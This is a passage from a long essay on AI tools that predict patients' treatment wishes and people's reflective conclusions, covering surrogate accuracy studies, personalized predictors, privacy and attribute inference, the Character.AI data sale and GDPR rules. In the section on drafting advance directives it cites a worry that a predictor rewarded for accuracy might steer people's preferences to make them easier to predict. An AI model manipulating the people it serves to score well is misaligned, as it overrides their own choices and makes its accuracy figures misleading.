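| Joining a standard drug trial or taking the drug | 78.5% | 74% |
| Forgoing life-prolonging treatment when recovery is unlikely (Meier and colleagues) | 94.6% | 81.3% |

(The comparison is a little unfair to surrogates, who don't know what most patients answered. In the last row, about 10% of partners said they had no idea, which counts as not being right. Leaving them out would raise the partners' accuracy to about 91%.)

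In the stroke study's fourth scenario, which concerned a different kind of drug trial, patients were more evenly divided, and agreement between patients and surrogates was no better than chance. A surrogate's personal knowledge would be most valuable for decisions like this, where patients' choices differ.

Surrogates are also more confident than these results justify. Over 80% of the Swiss respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. Confident respondents were more accurate on average but still made many mistakes.

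Surrogates probably make mistakes partly because they project their own preferences onto the patient. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence what they recommended for a patient with dementia.

### Predicting from surveys

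Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very crude alternative to surrogates. Their rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. Surveys of Americans had suggested that most people feel roughly this way. Many of the test scenarios gave no numbers, so for those the rule predicted "yes" if the likely outcome sounded positive and "no" if it sounded negative.

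The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, even though the rule uses no information about the individual patient and the surrogates had often known the patient for decades. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the researchers left out many of the harder scenarios.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the Patient Preference Predictor (P3). It would use large surveys that record people's treatment preferences together with facts such as their age, sex and religion. Suppose the patient is a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection. If 80% of similar women in the surveys had said they would refuse intensive care, her doctor and family would learn that she probably would too.

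The first working version built with machine learning came much later. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), published in NEJM AI, used data from 1,811 participants in a Swiss survey of older people to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, a second used data that hospital records are likely to contain, and a third added more information about the person's preferences.

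The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. Meier and colleagues found that 63.3% of people wanted CPR among the couples they took from the same Swiss survey. The two samples aren't identical, but if that rate applies here, predicting "yes" for everyone would be 63.3% accurate. The best model would then be about seven points more accurate and make about a fifth fewer errors.

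The advantage over partners also depends on how one counts partners who say they don't know. In the data from Meier and colleagues, 27.3% of respondents were wrong about their partner's wishes on CPR, and others chose "I have no idea". If 10% chose that option, about 63% of all respondents were right, compared with about 70% of those who guessed.

### Predicting from the patient's own data

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) first proposed this kind of predictor, called P4. A language model would be fine-tuned, or trained further, on material such as one patient's emails, blog posts and medical records. The family could describe the medical situation and ask the model what the patient would want. Other versions would learn from the patient's answers to hypothetical treatment questions, from experiments designed to reveal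 their values, or from what their relatives say about them.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer the critics of this proposal. Rid and Wendler are among the co-authors. They acknowledge that they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype, and they cite two kinds of evidence that one could work. The first is the Swiss prototype. (Two of its developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier argued that the P4 faced fundamental technical problems.)

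The second is the interview study by Park's team. Earp and colleagues say that about 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the study's 85% was the relative figure. The revised interview simulations matched about 69% of answers, which is close to the 68% for surrogates, although the questions were very different.

Direct evidence on medical choices is also mixed. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4, now an old model, predicted patients' choices with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. But Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, describe the earlier 70% as a result about average choices and say it remains unclear whether language models can predict how individuals differ.

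*Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a race towards ever more personal predictors, driven by the plausible hypothesis that more detailed data will make them more accurate. But if a P4 uses a patient's emails and scores 75% on questions where 75% of patients agree, it is no more accurate than always predicting the majority answer.

### Twelve pairs

In August 2026, researchers reported a small test of a personalized predictor trained on dilemmas. With 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, the predictor was right 81.7% of the time. Surrogates were right 55.0% of the time on their own and 61.7% when they could see the predictor's output.

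These percentages match 49, 33 and 37 correct predictions out of 60 decisions, or five decisions per pair. If those were the counts and every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 89% for the model and about 42% to 67% for unaided surrogates. Chance would be unlikely to produce such a large gap. But one person's five answers are not independent. Someone who refuses one aggressive treatment will often refuse the next, so a model that predicts one of their answers correctly will often predict the others too, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

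The benefit of showing surrogates the output is much less certain. The gain was four more correct decisions out of 60, and all four could have come from a single surrogate who went from one correct answer to five.

Twelve people are also too few to show how often a predictor fails badly. If it got one patient in ten completely wrong, perhaps because those patients belonged to a religious minority, a sample of 12 would include no such patient 28% of the time ($0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$). These surrogates were less accurate than those in the older studies, who were right 68% of the time, so the questions may have been harder than usual or the surrogates may have been unrepresentative.

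If the result holds up, surrogates gave the model surprisingly little weight. A surrogate who always followed it would have scored 81.7%, and one who always ignored it 55.0%. If surrogates followed it in a random share $f$ of the cases where they disagreed with it, their accuracy would be

$$55.0 + f \times (81.7 - 55.0) = 61.7$$

which gives $f \approx 0.25$. They made use of the model as if they had accepted its answer in only one disagreement out of four. Surrogates who could tell when the model was wrong would have beaten it, so whatever they knew about the patient did not help them choose when to trust it.

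One possible explanation is overconfidence, since most people believe they know their partner's wishes. Another is that some surrogates are not trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common theme was that the surrogate should determine how to make the decision, even if the patient would have preferred a different method. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they decided by the patient's best interests. A surrogate who decides that way could read a correct prediction, believe it and still choose something else. We don't know whether the surrogates in the August study reasoned this way.

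Critics have mostly had the opposite worry, that a family under great stress will find it hard to resist a machine that offers a single answer, or will feel obliged to justify disagreeing with it. The August result is weak evidence against this, but disagreeing with a prediction is much easier in a study than in a hospital corridor with a doctor waiting. Earp and colleagues, who discuss this concern, propose that using a P4 should be optional, that the human decision-makers remain responsible, and that hospitals first try it on a small scale while measuring how much pressure families feel.

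### What exactly is the target?

The Swiss participants answered a paper questionnaire at the end of an interview, without a briefing, a conversation with a doctor or a week to think about it. Unless they had already thought about resuscitation, their answers were closer to quick reactions than to considered judgments. A predictor trained on such answers predicts what people tick on a form, which may differ from what they would choose after thinking carefully about the illness they now have.

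Developers must also decide what counts as a correct prediction. In a blog post for BMJ, the developers of a tool for resuscitation decisions list several candidates, including the instruction in the patient's record, the one the patient would have wanted, and the one the patient and doctor would probably have agreed on. The last is closest to a conclusion reached through a specified process, but it depends on the doctor as well as the patient.

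The philosopher Schwan asks whether a P4 should predict the patient's actual choice or the choice that best fits their values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. They argue that doctors should not withhold an injected drug from an unconscious patient who would have refused it only because of a morbid fear of needles.

That answer makes a P4 harder to test. If a patient's values favour the drug but the patient said "no" on the questionnaire out of fear, the test would count a model's correct answer as an error. A high score on predicting stated choices is therefore only partial evidence that a P4 does what its designers want. Someone would also have to decide, case by case, which stated choices were due to fear or weakness of will.

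Real cases are even harder to check. Earp and colleagues give four reasons:

- There may be no record of what the patient wanted.
- The patient can't confirm the prediction while incapacitated.
- If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask afterwards.
- If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want, so their answer may differ from the one they would have given before.

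The last reason also makes success look better than it is. Patients who recovered after treatment may well be glad they received it, but those who might have said the opposite are more likely to be unable to answer.

Earp and colleagues suggest comparing all methods on hypothetical scenarios and, where possible, studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions from older data, then compare them with what the patient says shortly before losing capacity and, if possible, after recovering. This would help with decisions that patients can foresee, as in a slow illness, but not with sudden ones, as after a car crash.

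Wilkinson and colleagues add that people often can't anticipate what they will want in circumstances they have never experienced. Using people's forecasts both to train a predictor and to check it would be circular. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a "digital life model", which would combine a simulation of the person with evidence about how similar people's views changed once they were in the situation. Of the medical proposals, this one comes closest to predicting what a person would conclude after reflection. It needs records of what people expected and what they later thought, and its designers would have to decide who counts as similar. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest testing it first on lower-stakes decisions.

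### Predicting words and predicting choices

In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin objects that language models learn to predict the next piece of a text, which is a different task from predicting a medical choice. A model of the atmosphere also makes predictions, but nobody expects more data to enable it to predict medical preferences.

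Sharadin also points out that a language model's answers can change with the politeness or punctuation of the question. A family that asks whether their father would want to "keep fighting" might get a different answer from one that asks whether he would want "invasive ventilation". Since fine-tuning can change which wordings work well, someone would have to check the wording again for each patient's model.

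Earp and colleagues reply that developers can systematically test different wordings and combine the answers, and that framing affects human surrogates too. They answer the first objection by citing evidence that language models can already infer people's preferences outside medicine, and say that only experiments can show whether the models can also do this for treatment decisions.

Sharadin is right that skill at one kind of prediction doesn't guarantee skill at another. But the comparison with the atmosphere is too strong, because people often write about what they want and why, whereas air pressure contains no such information. The objection also applies only to some designs, since a developer can train a model directly on treatment choices, as the Swiss team did. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, small models fitted to a person's own choices did much better than language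 models given the same choices in a prompt. So a personal predictor might work even if a language model fine-tuned on emails does not.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 doesn't help whether or not the patient's messages and records contain clear evidence of what they would want. If there is clear evidence, the family should read it directly. Otherwise, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training data, and its answer will reflect what people in general say while appearing to come from the patient.

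Her example is a woman with brain damage after a car crash, who might survive on life support but would be completely paralysed. Suppose that a month earlier she had messaged a close friend that she could think of nothing worse. A P4 might correctly predict that she wouldn't want life support, but her family would learn more from reading the conversation, which shows the remark was recent, serious and part of a long discussion. Fine-tuning loses most of this context, and nobody can reliably trace the model's answer back to the message.

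In a harder version, the woman belonged for most of her life to a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin. She recently told a friend that she doubts this, but kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani argues that a fine-tuned model would tend to reproduce the view that appears most often in the data, so her most recent and candid thoughts would be lost.

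She proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. One way to build it is as follows:

1. A program divides the patient's texts into short passages and keeps the date, source and context of each.
2. An embedding model turns every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The doctor enters a question, and a language model rewrites it as two statements, one for the treatment and one against.
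4. The program finds the passages closest to each statement and shows them word for word, with links to the originals.

The churchgoer's family would see her old view in one list and her doubts in the other, and could judge for themselves why she told different people different things. This is an advantage over a single answer, but relatives may also read messages she never meant them to see. Marchegiani considers this risk greater for her retriever than for a P4.

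The dilemma is less persuasive when the evidence consists of many weak clues. Suppose half of similar patients would want life support, and the patient has made three remarks that don't state a preference but are each twice as common among people who would want it as among people who wouldn't. One such remark raises the chance that the patient would want it from 50% to 67%. If the remarks are independent, all three raise it to 89%, because each doubles the odds, taking them from 1:1 to 8:1. A good model could combine clues like these when a relative might not.

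Marchegiani's sample output lists registering as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and a remark about the importance of faith as evidence for it. Both need a lot of interpretation, which the retriever leaves to surrogates, who predict patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time. She accepts this as the honest approach when the evidence is mixed, and says hiding the conflict would give the family false certainty.

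She also concedes that the accuracy of a P4 without direct evidence is an open empirical question. But she says developers should compare it with a retriever as well as with unaided surrogates, and that only a significant advantage would justify the loss of transparency. That seems a fair test. The two tools could also work together. A program would retrieve the relevant passages, and a model would give a probability based only on them. The family could read everything the model had used and ignore the number if they found the passages more convincing.

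### Do group statistics respect the patient?

Some critics would object to using the P3 even if it turned out to be more accurate than any relative. Sharadin compares it to setting a criminal's sentence partly by how often people of the same race reoffend. Even if the correlation is real, the sentence should depend on facts about this offender. Similarly, a decision about resuscitation should depend on what disposes this patient to accept or refuse it, not on what other people of the same race prefer.

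The P4 was meant to answer this objection, but the example with three remarks shows that a model using personal data still relies partly on group statistics. An estimate that a remark is twice as common among people who want life support has to come from data about other people. Relatives do something similar when they take "I hate hospitals" as a sign that someone would refuse intensive care, because they rely on what people usually mean by it.

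It still matters to the critics that a patient could give "I hate hospitals" as a reason for refusing treatment, but would hardly give "I am a 70-year-old man with a degree". Starke and Jox go further and hold that respecting a patient means understanding and applying the patient's own reasoning. Earp and colleagues reply that if a patient wouldn't want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why. They add that a P4 could point to a reason for the family to assess. For example, it could find an old email in which the patient, writing to someone whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, said he would never want to be kept alive like that.

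Marchegiani discusses a different objection, from the philosopher Annoni, who argues that autonomy requires the patient to have expressed a preference through an act of self-determination, such as signing a directive. An inclination that a program detects in old messages is not such an act, however accurate the program is. If Annoni is right, better data and models will not meet this requirement, though they may still help give patients treatment they would have liked.

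One response, suggested by Shalowitz and colleagues, is to let people state in an advance directive whether a relative should choose their treatment or a statistical prediction should determine it, in case they lose the ability to decide. Someone who chooses the prediction has made a decision about their own care, even if the prediction is based only on their age and religion.

When a patient has neither a directive nor a relative, the alternative to a predictor is often a doctor's guess, and doctors have tended to predict less accurately than relatives. Earp and colleagues think these patients are among those with the most to gain from a predictor, but note that they are also especially vulnerable, since no one who knows them is there to object to a bad prediction.

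### Correcting the prediction in advance

Many of these problems would shrink if patients could see the model's predictions before losing capacity. Ballantyne and Style suggested using a P4 to draft an advance directive, which the person could then approve or edit, perhaps with their family. Milian and Bhattacharyya proposed a similar idea, called a P4-Assisted Living Will.

Most people never complete an advance directive, and no form covers every situation. A model could make directives easier to write by drafting answers for fifty scenarios, so that the person could concentrate on those that look wrong. The woman in Marchegiani's example could delete the prediction that she would want to stay on life support and explain that she no longer shares her church's view.

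Some critics would rather spend the money on ordinary directives. The bioethicist Mertes compares the P4 to an elaborate substitute for a simple hammer. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns for directives have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment at the end of life more consistent with patients' goals. That is a reason to try something new, but a directive drafted by a P4 could fail for the same reasons as any other. Doctors may not find it, or it may not fit the situation.

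A draft can also influence the person who reads it. Sharadin worries that training a system only to predict accurately could reward it for making people's preferences easier to predict, as a video site might by steering viewers towards certain content. Such a system can't change the earlier wishes of a patient who is already unconscious, but it could influence someone who is tired of medical questions and clicks "approve" fifty times. The model would then appear almost perfectly accurate.

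As a safeguard, the person could answer a random ten of the fifty questions before seeing any predictions. If the model matches only six of those answers, the person has reason to check the other forty predictions carefully. The ten answers would also test the model's accuracy better than the approved drafts, because the predictions could not have influenced them. For the questions that matter most, the person could talk to a doctor before answering and answer again a few weeks later, so that the directive records a considered decision rather than just a reaction to the model's guess.

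## Privacy: what a prediction reveals and whose data it needs

Suppose a program reads Nadia's interview about the job in another city and gives an 80% chance that, after a year of living apart, she would decide to leave her partner. She talked about rents, her last move and what the two of them do at weekends, and she wouldn't mind a friend reading the transcript. The prediction is far more sensitive, because it attributes to her a decision she hasn't made or mentioned to anyone. Her partner might react to it before she has considered the question.

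She also can't easily rebut a claim about what she would conclude after a year she hasn't lived through. If someone had leaked one of her messages instead, she could explain what she had meant.

Wrong predictions can do as much harm as correct ones. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 members of a strict church would leave it after long reflection. A program flags 80% of those 50 and, by mistake, 10% of the other 950. Its list has 135 people on it, 40 who would leave and 95 who would stay. If the church's elders saw the list, they would wrongly suspect about 70% of the people on it.

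### Guessing what someone has not said

Attribute inference means working out a personal characteristic that someone hasn't disclosed, using other things they have written or done. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual procedure with a language model, in which the attacker puts a person's texts into a prompt and asks for a guess about each attribute, such as age, location or gender. No special training is necessary. Researchers commonly report how often the first guess is right and how often one of the first three is. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a model that guesses Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, in that order, for someone in Qatar is wrong by the first measure and right by the second.

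Staab and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models could infer attributes such as location, income and place of birth from 520 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95% of the time. It cost roughly a hundredth as much as people doing the same work and took roughly a 240th of the time. However, the test only covered attributes that human readers had worked out from the profile with some confidence. So the result shows that a stranger no longer needs patience or skill to find what a careful reader could find, not that a model can discover 85% of what people keep to themselves. GPT-4 is an old model, and there is little reason to expect current ones to be worse at this.

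A model may need only one message to attempt a guess about a person. *InferPriv* (2026) tests how much AI assistants reveal about their users by showing a model one outgoing message, without the user's other data, and allowing it three guesses. The model must name the underlying attribute, so an answer like "needs a lift" doesn't count. For example, a request to move a weekly meeting away from Friday afternoons might lead it to guess the sender's religion.

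Convictions seem harder to infer than ages and addresses. Even when given two-hour interviews, Park and colleagues' simulations matched people's survey answers only about ten percentage points more often than the most common answer did, and some of that gain came from things participants had stated outright. A conviction that someone has not yet reached should be even harder to infer, but the person reading the prediction may not know that.

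One defence is to remove revealing clues from the text before a model processes it. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) measures how much a model can still infer after such editing, and aims to remove only clues that don't matter for the user's task. This works well for a request to fix a spreadsheet, but less well for predicting a verdict, because the revealing clues are often the useful ones. Without Nadia's remarks about her partner, the program would have had little to distinguish her from anyone else with a job offer.

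### The record of someone changing their mind

Predicting what someone would conclude after reflection requires records of people reflecting, including dialogues, first drafts, web searches and answers they later abandoned. Alice might be happy to state her considered view on abortion in public, but she would probably not want to publish a record of the hour she spent trying out the opposite view, admitting what she didn't know and describing a friend's experience. Anyone with that record could quote a draft she had abandoned as if it were her opinion.

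A model that has learned from a person's records can leak them. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of an AI agent's security, summarizes earlier work in which researchers extracted private information from an agent's memory by querying the agent, and got language models to reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. A language model fine-tuned on a person's emails is therefore partly a copy of those emails and needs similar protection.

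The record can also outlast the company that promised to protect it. Character.AI let people talk with invented characters. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that these conversations could last weeks or months and that the company stored every exchange. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction the platform with its users' data.

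In November, the attorneys general of 41 US states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to reject the planned sale of Character.AI chats. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which relays a statement by California's attorney general, the data covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors, and the data linked each chat to a user's profile. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it didn't sell personal information. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only disclosed bidder was formed a day before the company picked it.

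A buyer won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced that user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The price is about $1.50 per US account for both the platform and the chats.

The data on offer also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. These scores are the company's inferences, so users could not know them just from remembering what they had typed. A new owner could use the chats to make predictions that the original company never attempted. A privacy policy offers limited protection, because US bankruptcy law allows a court to approve a sale that departs from the policy after appointing an ombudsman to review the privacy issues.

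### Other people's answers

Refusing to take part would protect Nadia less than she might expect. Suppose 400 people who resemble her in age, job and family situation have volunteered records of what they decided about moving, and 340 of them stayed where they were. A program that knows only those facts about Nadia predicts an 85% chance that she will stay. If she had volunteered her own record too, the figure would have been 85.0% (341 out of 401) if she had stayed, or 84.8% (340 out of 401) if she had moved. Her refusal therefore changes the prediction about her by at most 0.2 percentage points.

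All 400 people may have given informed consent, and none of them revealed anything about Nadia, but their combined data made it possible to infer something about her without her consent. Collaborative filtering and informed-opinion imputation both depend on this kind of inference. The facts they need about the target can be trivial. In an example invented by Marchegiani, a model has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. She doubts that such correlations would be reliable, but even if they were, ordering a takeaway would not amount to consenting to a prediction about one's end-of-life choices.

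Refusing to share data can reveal information about a person. Suppose 20 of 100 people hold an unpopular view, and 15 of those 20 decline to share their data, compared with 10 of the other 80. Of the 25 who declined, 60% hold the view. A program that uses refusal as evidence would therefore raise its estimate of the chance that a person holds the view from 20% to 60% for everyone who declined, including the ten who don't hold it and declined because they value their privacy.

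Records also contain information about people other than their author. Nadia's interview describes what her partner wants, though her partner never spoke to the interviewer. The proposals to predict patients' choices from their emails have the same problem, since every email involves a second person.

People have always made guesses like these. A neighbour who knows that most families on the street vote for one party will assume that a new family does too. A company's guesses differ mainly in scale and detail, because it can make thousands about each of millions of people and store them all. Since people learn such patterns in everyday life, it would be unreasonable to demand everyone's consent before anyone learns one. It makes more sense to regulate the act of applying a pattern to a named person.

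### What European law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mostly takes that approach. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Opinions and assessments can count. The EU Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are personal data of the candidate. A file that says "Nadia: 85% likely to stay" is very probably personal data too, even though the 400 records behind it belong to other people. (The law is less tidy than this suggests, since the same court had decided in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data.)

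The GDPR prohibits processing some kinds of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These special categories include political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation.

In 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court ruled on whether this protection extends to information that can only be inferred. A Lithuanian law required certain people in publicly funded jobs to declare their private interests, and an authority published most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from that name, though the name isn't sensitive in itself. The Court held that publishing data which indirectly reveal sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data, because a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of the stronger protection. On this reading, the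 name of Nadia's partner in her transcript may also be special-category data.

The Court added in a 2023 case about Meta that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, which helps people whom a program has labelled wrongly. It remains unclear whether a belief that someone would hold only after reflection is one of their "political opinions" or "philosophical beliefs", because both rulings concerned facts about people as they are. A cautious developer would treat a predicted conviction as covered, because it usually also reveals something about the person's present leanings.

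In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A leaked draft would have limited the stronger protection to information that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait and explicitly excluded anything obtained by comparison or deduction, the business news site PYMNTS reported. That would have undone the 2022 ruling and left most predicted convictions with only ordinary protection. The Commission dropped the change before publication, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. The chair of the EU's board of data protection authorities told reporters she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

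The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing one, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Talks between the institutions on the proposed changes can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, so the GDPR's present rules still apply.

A proposed exception would let developers keep sensitive data that end up in an AI system by accident. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that this would weaken protection for both inferred and explicit sensitive data. A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would limit the exception to incidental leftovers. It would exclude data that users give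 the system once it is running and data that the developer needs for its purpose. A program built to predict religious or political verdicts needs sensitive data, so under that draft it could not rely on the exception.

The member states' wording on AI in general worries campaigners more. noyb, the privacy group that Max Schrems founded, reads the October text in *AI* (2026) as presuming that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI", so that they needn't ask for consent. The June draft said only that such an interest may exist "where appropriate", and not where the person's own interests or rights outweigh it. If noyb's reading is right and the text becomes law, a company could train a predictor on old chats without asking the people who wrote them, and those people would have to object afterwards.

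### Seeing, correcting and refusing a prediction

The GDPR gives Nadia a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, which should include its predictions. She can get less information about how the company made them. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* explains that if a company regards this information as a trade secret (an algorithm for assessing credit, for example), it must give it to an authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Companies can also refuse abusive requests. IDPC's *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, describes the case of a man who subscribed to an optician's newsletter and requested his data 13 days later. The Court of Justice ruled that a company may refuse even a first request if the person makes it solely to claim compensation. This is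 unlikely to affect someone who only wants to know what a program has concluded about them.

Correcting a prediction is much harder. People can demand that inaccurate data be corrected, but Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, point out that they must supply objectively verifiable evidence of the accurate version. Such evidence is easy to supply for a misspelled address, but to get it for a predicted verdict, Nadia would have to move to the other city for a year and see what she decides. Even if she then stayed with her partner, she would not have shown that 80% was wrong, since a correct 80% forecast fails one time in five. Her best argument might be that the program used false information or is poorly calibrated, but she is unlikely to have the data to check its calibration.

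She can refuse in several ways. If the company relies on her consent, she can withdraw it. If it relies on its own legitimate interests, she can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. She also has a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on a 2023 ruling about credit scores, notes that this right covers decisions based on inferred profiles as well as on data people provided themselves. The Court held that producing a score can already be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same logic, an employer that rejected everyone with a low predicted chance of staying could not avoid the rule by having a manager sign the letters. The rule probably does not apply when a person reads a prediction, discusses it and then makes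 up their own mind.

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that these rights leave a gap. In its account, the Court has used data protection law to check the data that go into an analysis, but not to ensure that the conclusions are accurate. The paper proposes that anyone drawing high-risk inferences should have to justify them in advance, by showing that the data are an acceptable basis, that the inference is relevant to the purpose and that the method is statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences that fail to meet these requirements. This suits predicted verdicts well because the company, which has the test results, would bear the burden of proof, and Nadia would not have to prove something about her own future.

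### What protection costs

Developers can also limit the exposure through the design of the predictor. No single measure covers everything.

| Safeguard | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on the person's own device | A company, its buyers or hackers reading the record | Anyone who unlocks the device or sees the prediction |
| Asking fewer questions | A large record existing at all | Inference from the answers that remain |
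| Differential privacy | Someone learning what one contributor answered | Predictions about people who resemble the contributors |
| Retrieving the person's own words | A program attributing invented views to them | Relatives reading messages they were never meant to see |
| Deletion | Later sales and leaks | Copies, and patterns a model has already learned |
| Limits on use | Employers or insurers acting on the prediction | Anyone who ignores the limits, or buys the data free of them |

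Running the model on a phone need not make it less accurate. With a latent-factor model, Alice's phone could download the average and loading of each question, then calculate her factor from answers that never leave the device. The result would be the same as on a server. The small networks that Dickerson and colleagues fitted to people's kidney decisions would also run on any phone. But a program needs a capable language model to read interviews. Replacing GPT-4o with a much newer model improved Park and colleagues' interview simulations by 5 percentage points, so a phone model a few generations behind might lose about that much.

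How much accuracy a forecaster loses by collecting less data depends on the question. Park and colleagues' simulations lost nine percentage points of accuracy when they used only demographic facts instead of the interview. Giving Peng and colleagues' digital twins hundreds of answers per person reduced privacy but barely improved accuracy. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% from personalization on LaMP, a set of tasks such as writing headlines in a particular person's style. Those tasks depend on knowing someone's habits and don't involve reflection, so they are a poor guide to what a forecaster would lose by collecting less. A forecaster can measure the loss directly by removing one type of data at a time, and stop collecting whatever doesn't help.

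Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Suppose 20 of 100 people changed their minds after a briefing. One person's answer can shift that share by 1 percentage point, so a standard method adds random noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ points, or 2 points when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The program might then publish 18.3% or 21.6% instead of 20%. Any published figure would have been at most $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely if Bob had answered differently, so people can learn little about Bob's answer from it.

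The noise would average only 0.02 points with 10,000 people, but 20 points with ten. It therefore reduces accuracy mainly for small groups, such as religious minorities. A model trained on the majority is already likely to get these groups' verdicts wrong.

Differential privacy protects the people who contribute data, so it does not protect Nadia in the example with the 400 volunteers. To protect the subject of a prediction in the same way, the program would have to randomize the prediction itself. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a yes/no verdict, it would report its actual prediction 62% of the time and the opposite 38% of the time. A predictor with 82% accuracy would then be right only 58% of the time, which makes it nearly useless.

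Retrieval only finds passages, and whoever reads them still has to make the prediction, so retrieval alone has no predictive accuracy. Nobody has yet measured how much the passages would improve that prediction.

A developer who plans for deletion can delete people's answers with little loss of accuracy. Alice's factor in the earlier example was 0.3/3 = 0.10, and the program needs only those two sums to update it. If she gives a new answer with a loading of 1 and a residual of 0.3, the factor becomes (0.3 + 0.3)/(3 + 1) = 0.15. The program can delete each answer right after adding it to the sums. Accuracy suffers only when the developer re-estimates the loadings, because the sums were calculated with the old loadings and can't be recalculated without the deleted answers. Deleting someone's data from a trained language model is much harder. The Council's June draft accepts that removing sensitive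 data may be impossible without rebuilding the model, and in that case would require the developer to prevent the model from using the data in its outputs.

Limits on use don't reduce accuracy, but they work only as long as someone enforces them, and Character.AI's users had only a written promise. A limit is more reliable when the system never produces the sensitive output. For many purposes, a program could show Nadia, and nobody else, that her answer is likely to change, without showing the direction. She would know that the question deserves more thought, and anyone who later bought the company's files would not find her predicted conclusion in them.

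## Whether an idealized verdict has authority over the person

Suppose Nadia reads a correct forecast that she would take a job in another city after a week of careful thought, but right now she wants to stay. She could reasonably ask why a conclusion she hasn't reached should count for more than the one she holds now. She could also ask whether there is only one conclusion she would reach.

Philosophers took an interest in such hypothetical conclusions because people can want things that would be bad for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. People can also fail to want things that would be good for them. For example, someone who would love pineapple may have no wish to try it.

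These cases are awkward for subjectivists, who hold that a person's own desires determine what is good for that person. They can't call the marriage bad regardless of anyone's desires, because that would appeal to an outside standard. They usually answer that the desires that count are the ones she would have if she were better informed. This lets them say she is mistaken about the marriage while still judging it by her own preferences.

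Some mistakes are easy to correct this way. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin. Learning that it is petrol corrects his mistake without changing his desire for gin. Nadia's problem is harder because she may know the salary, the rent and the train times and still have to decide how much her career matters compared with her relationship. A theory of idealized preferences has to help her too, since otherwise it offers little more than advice to check the facts.

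### Four accounts of the better-informed self

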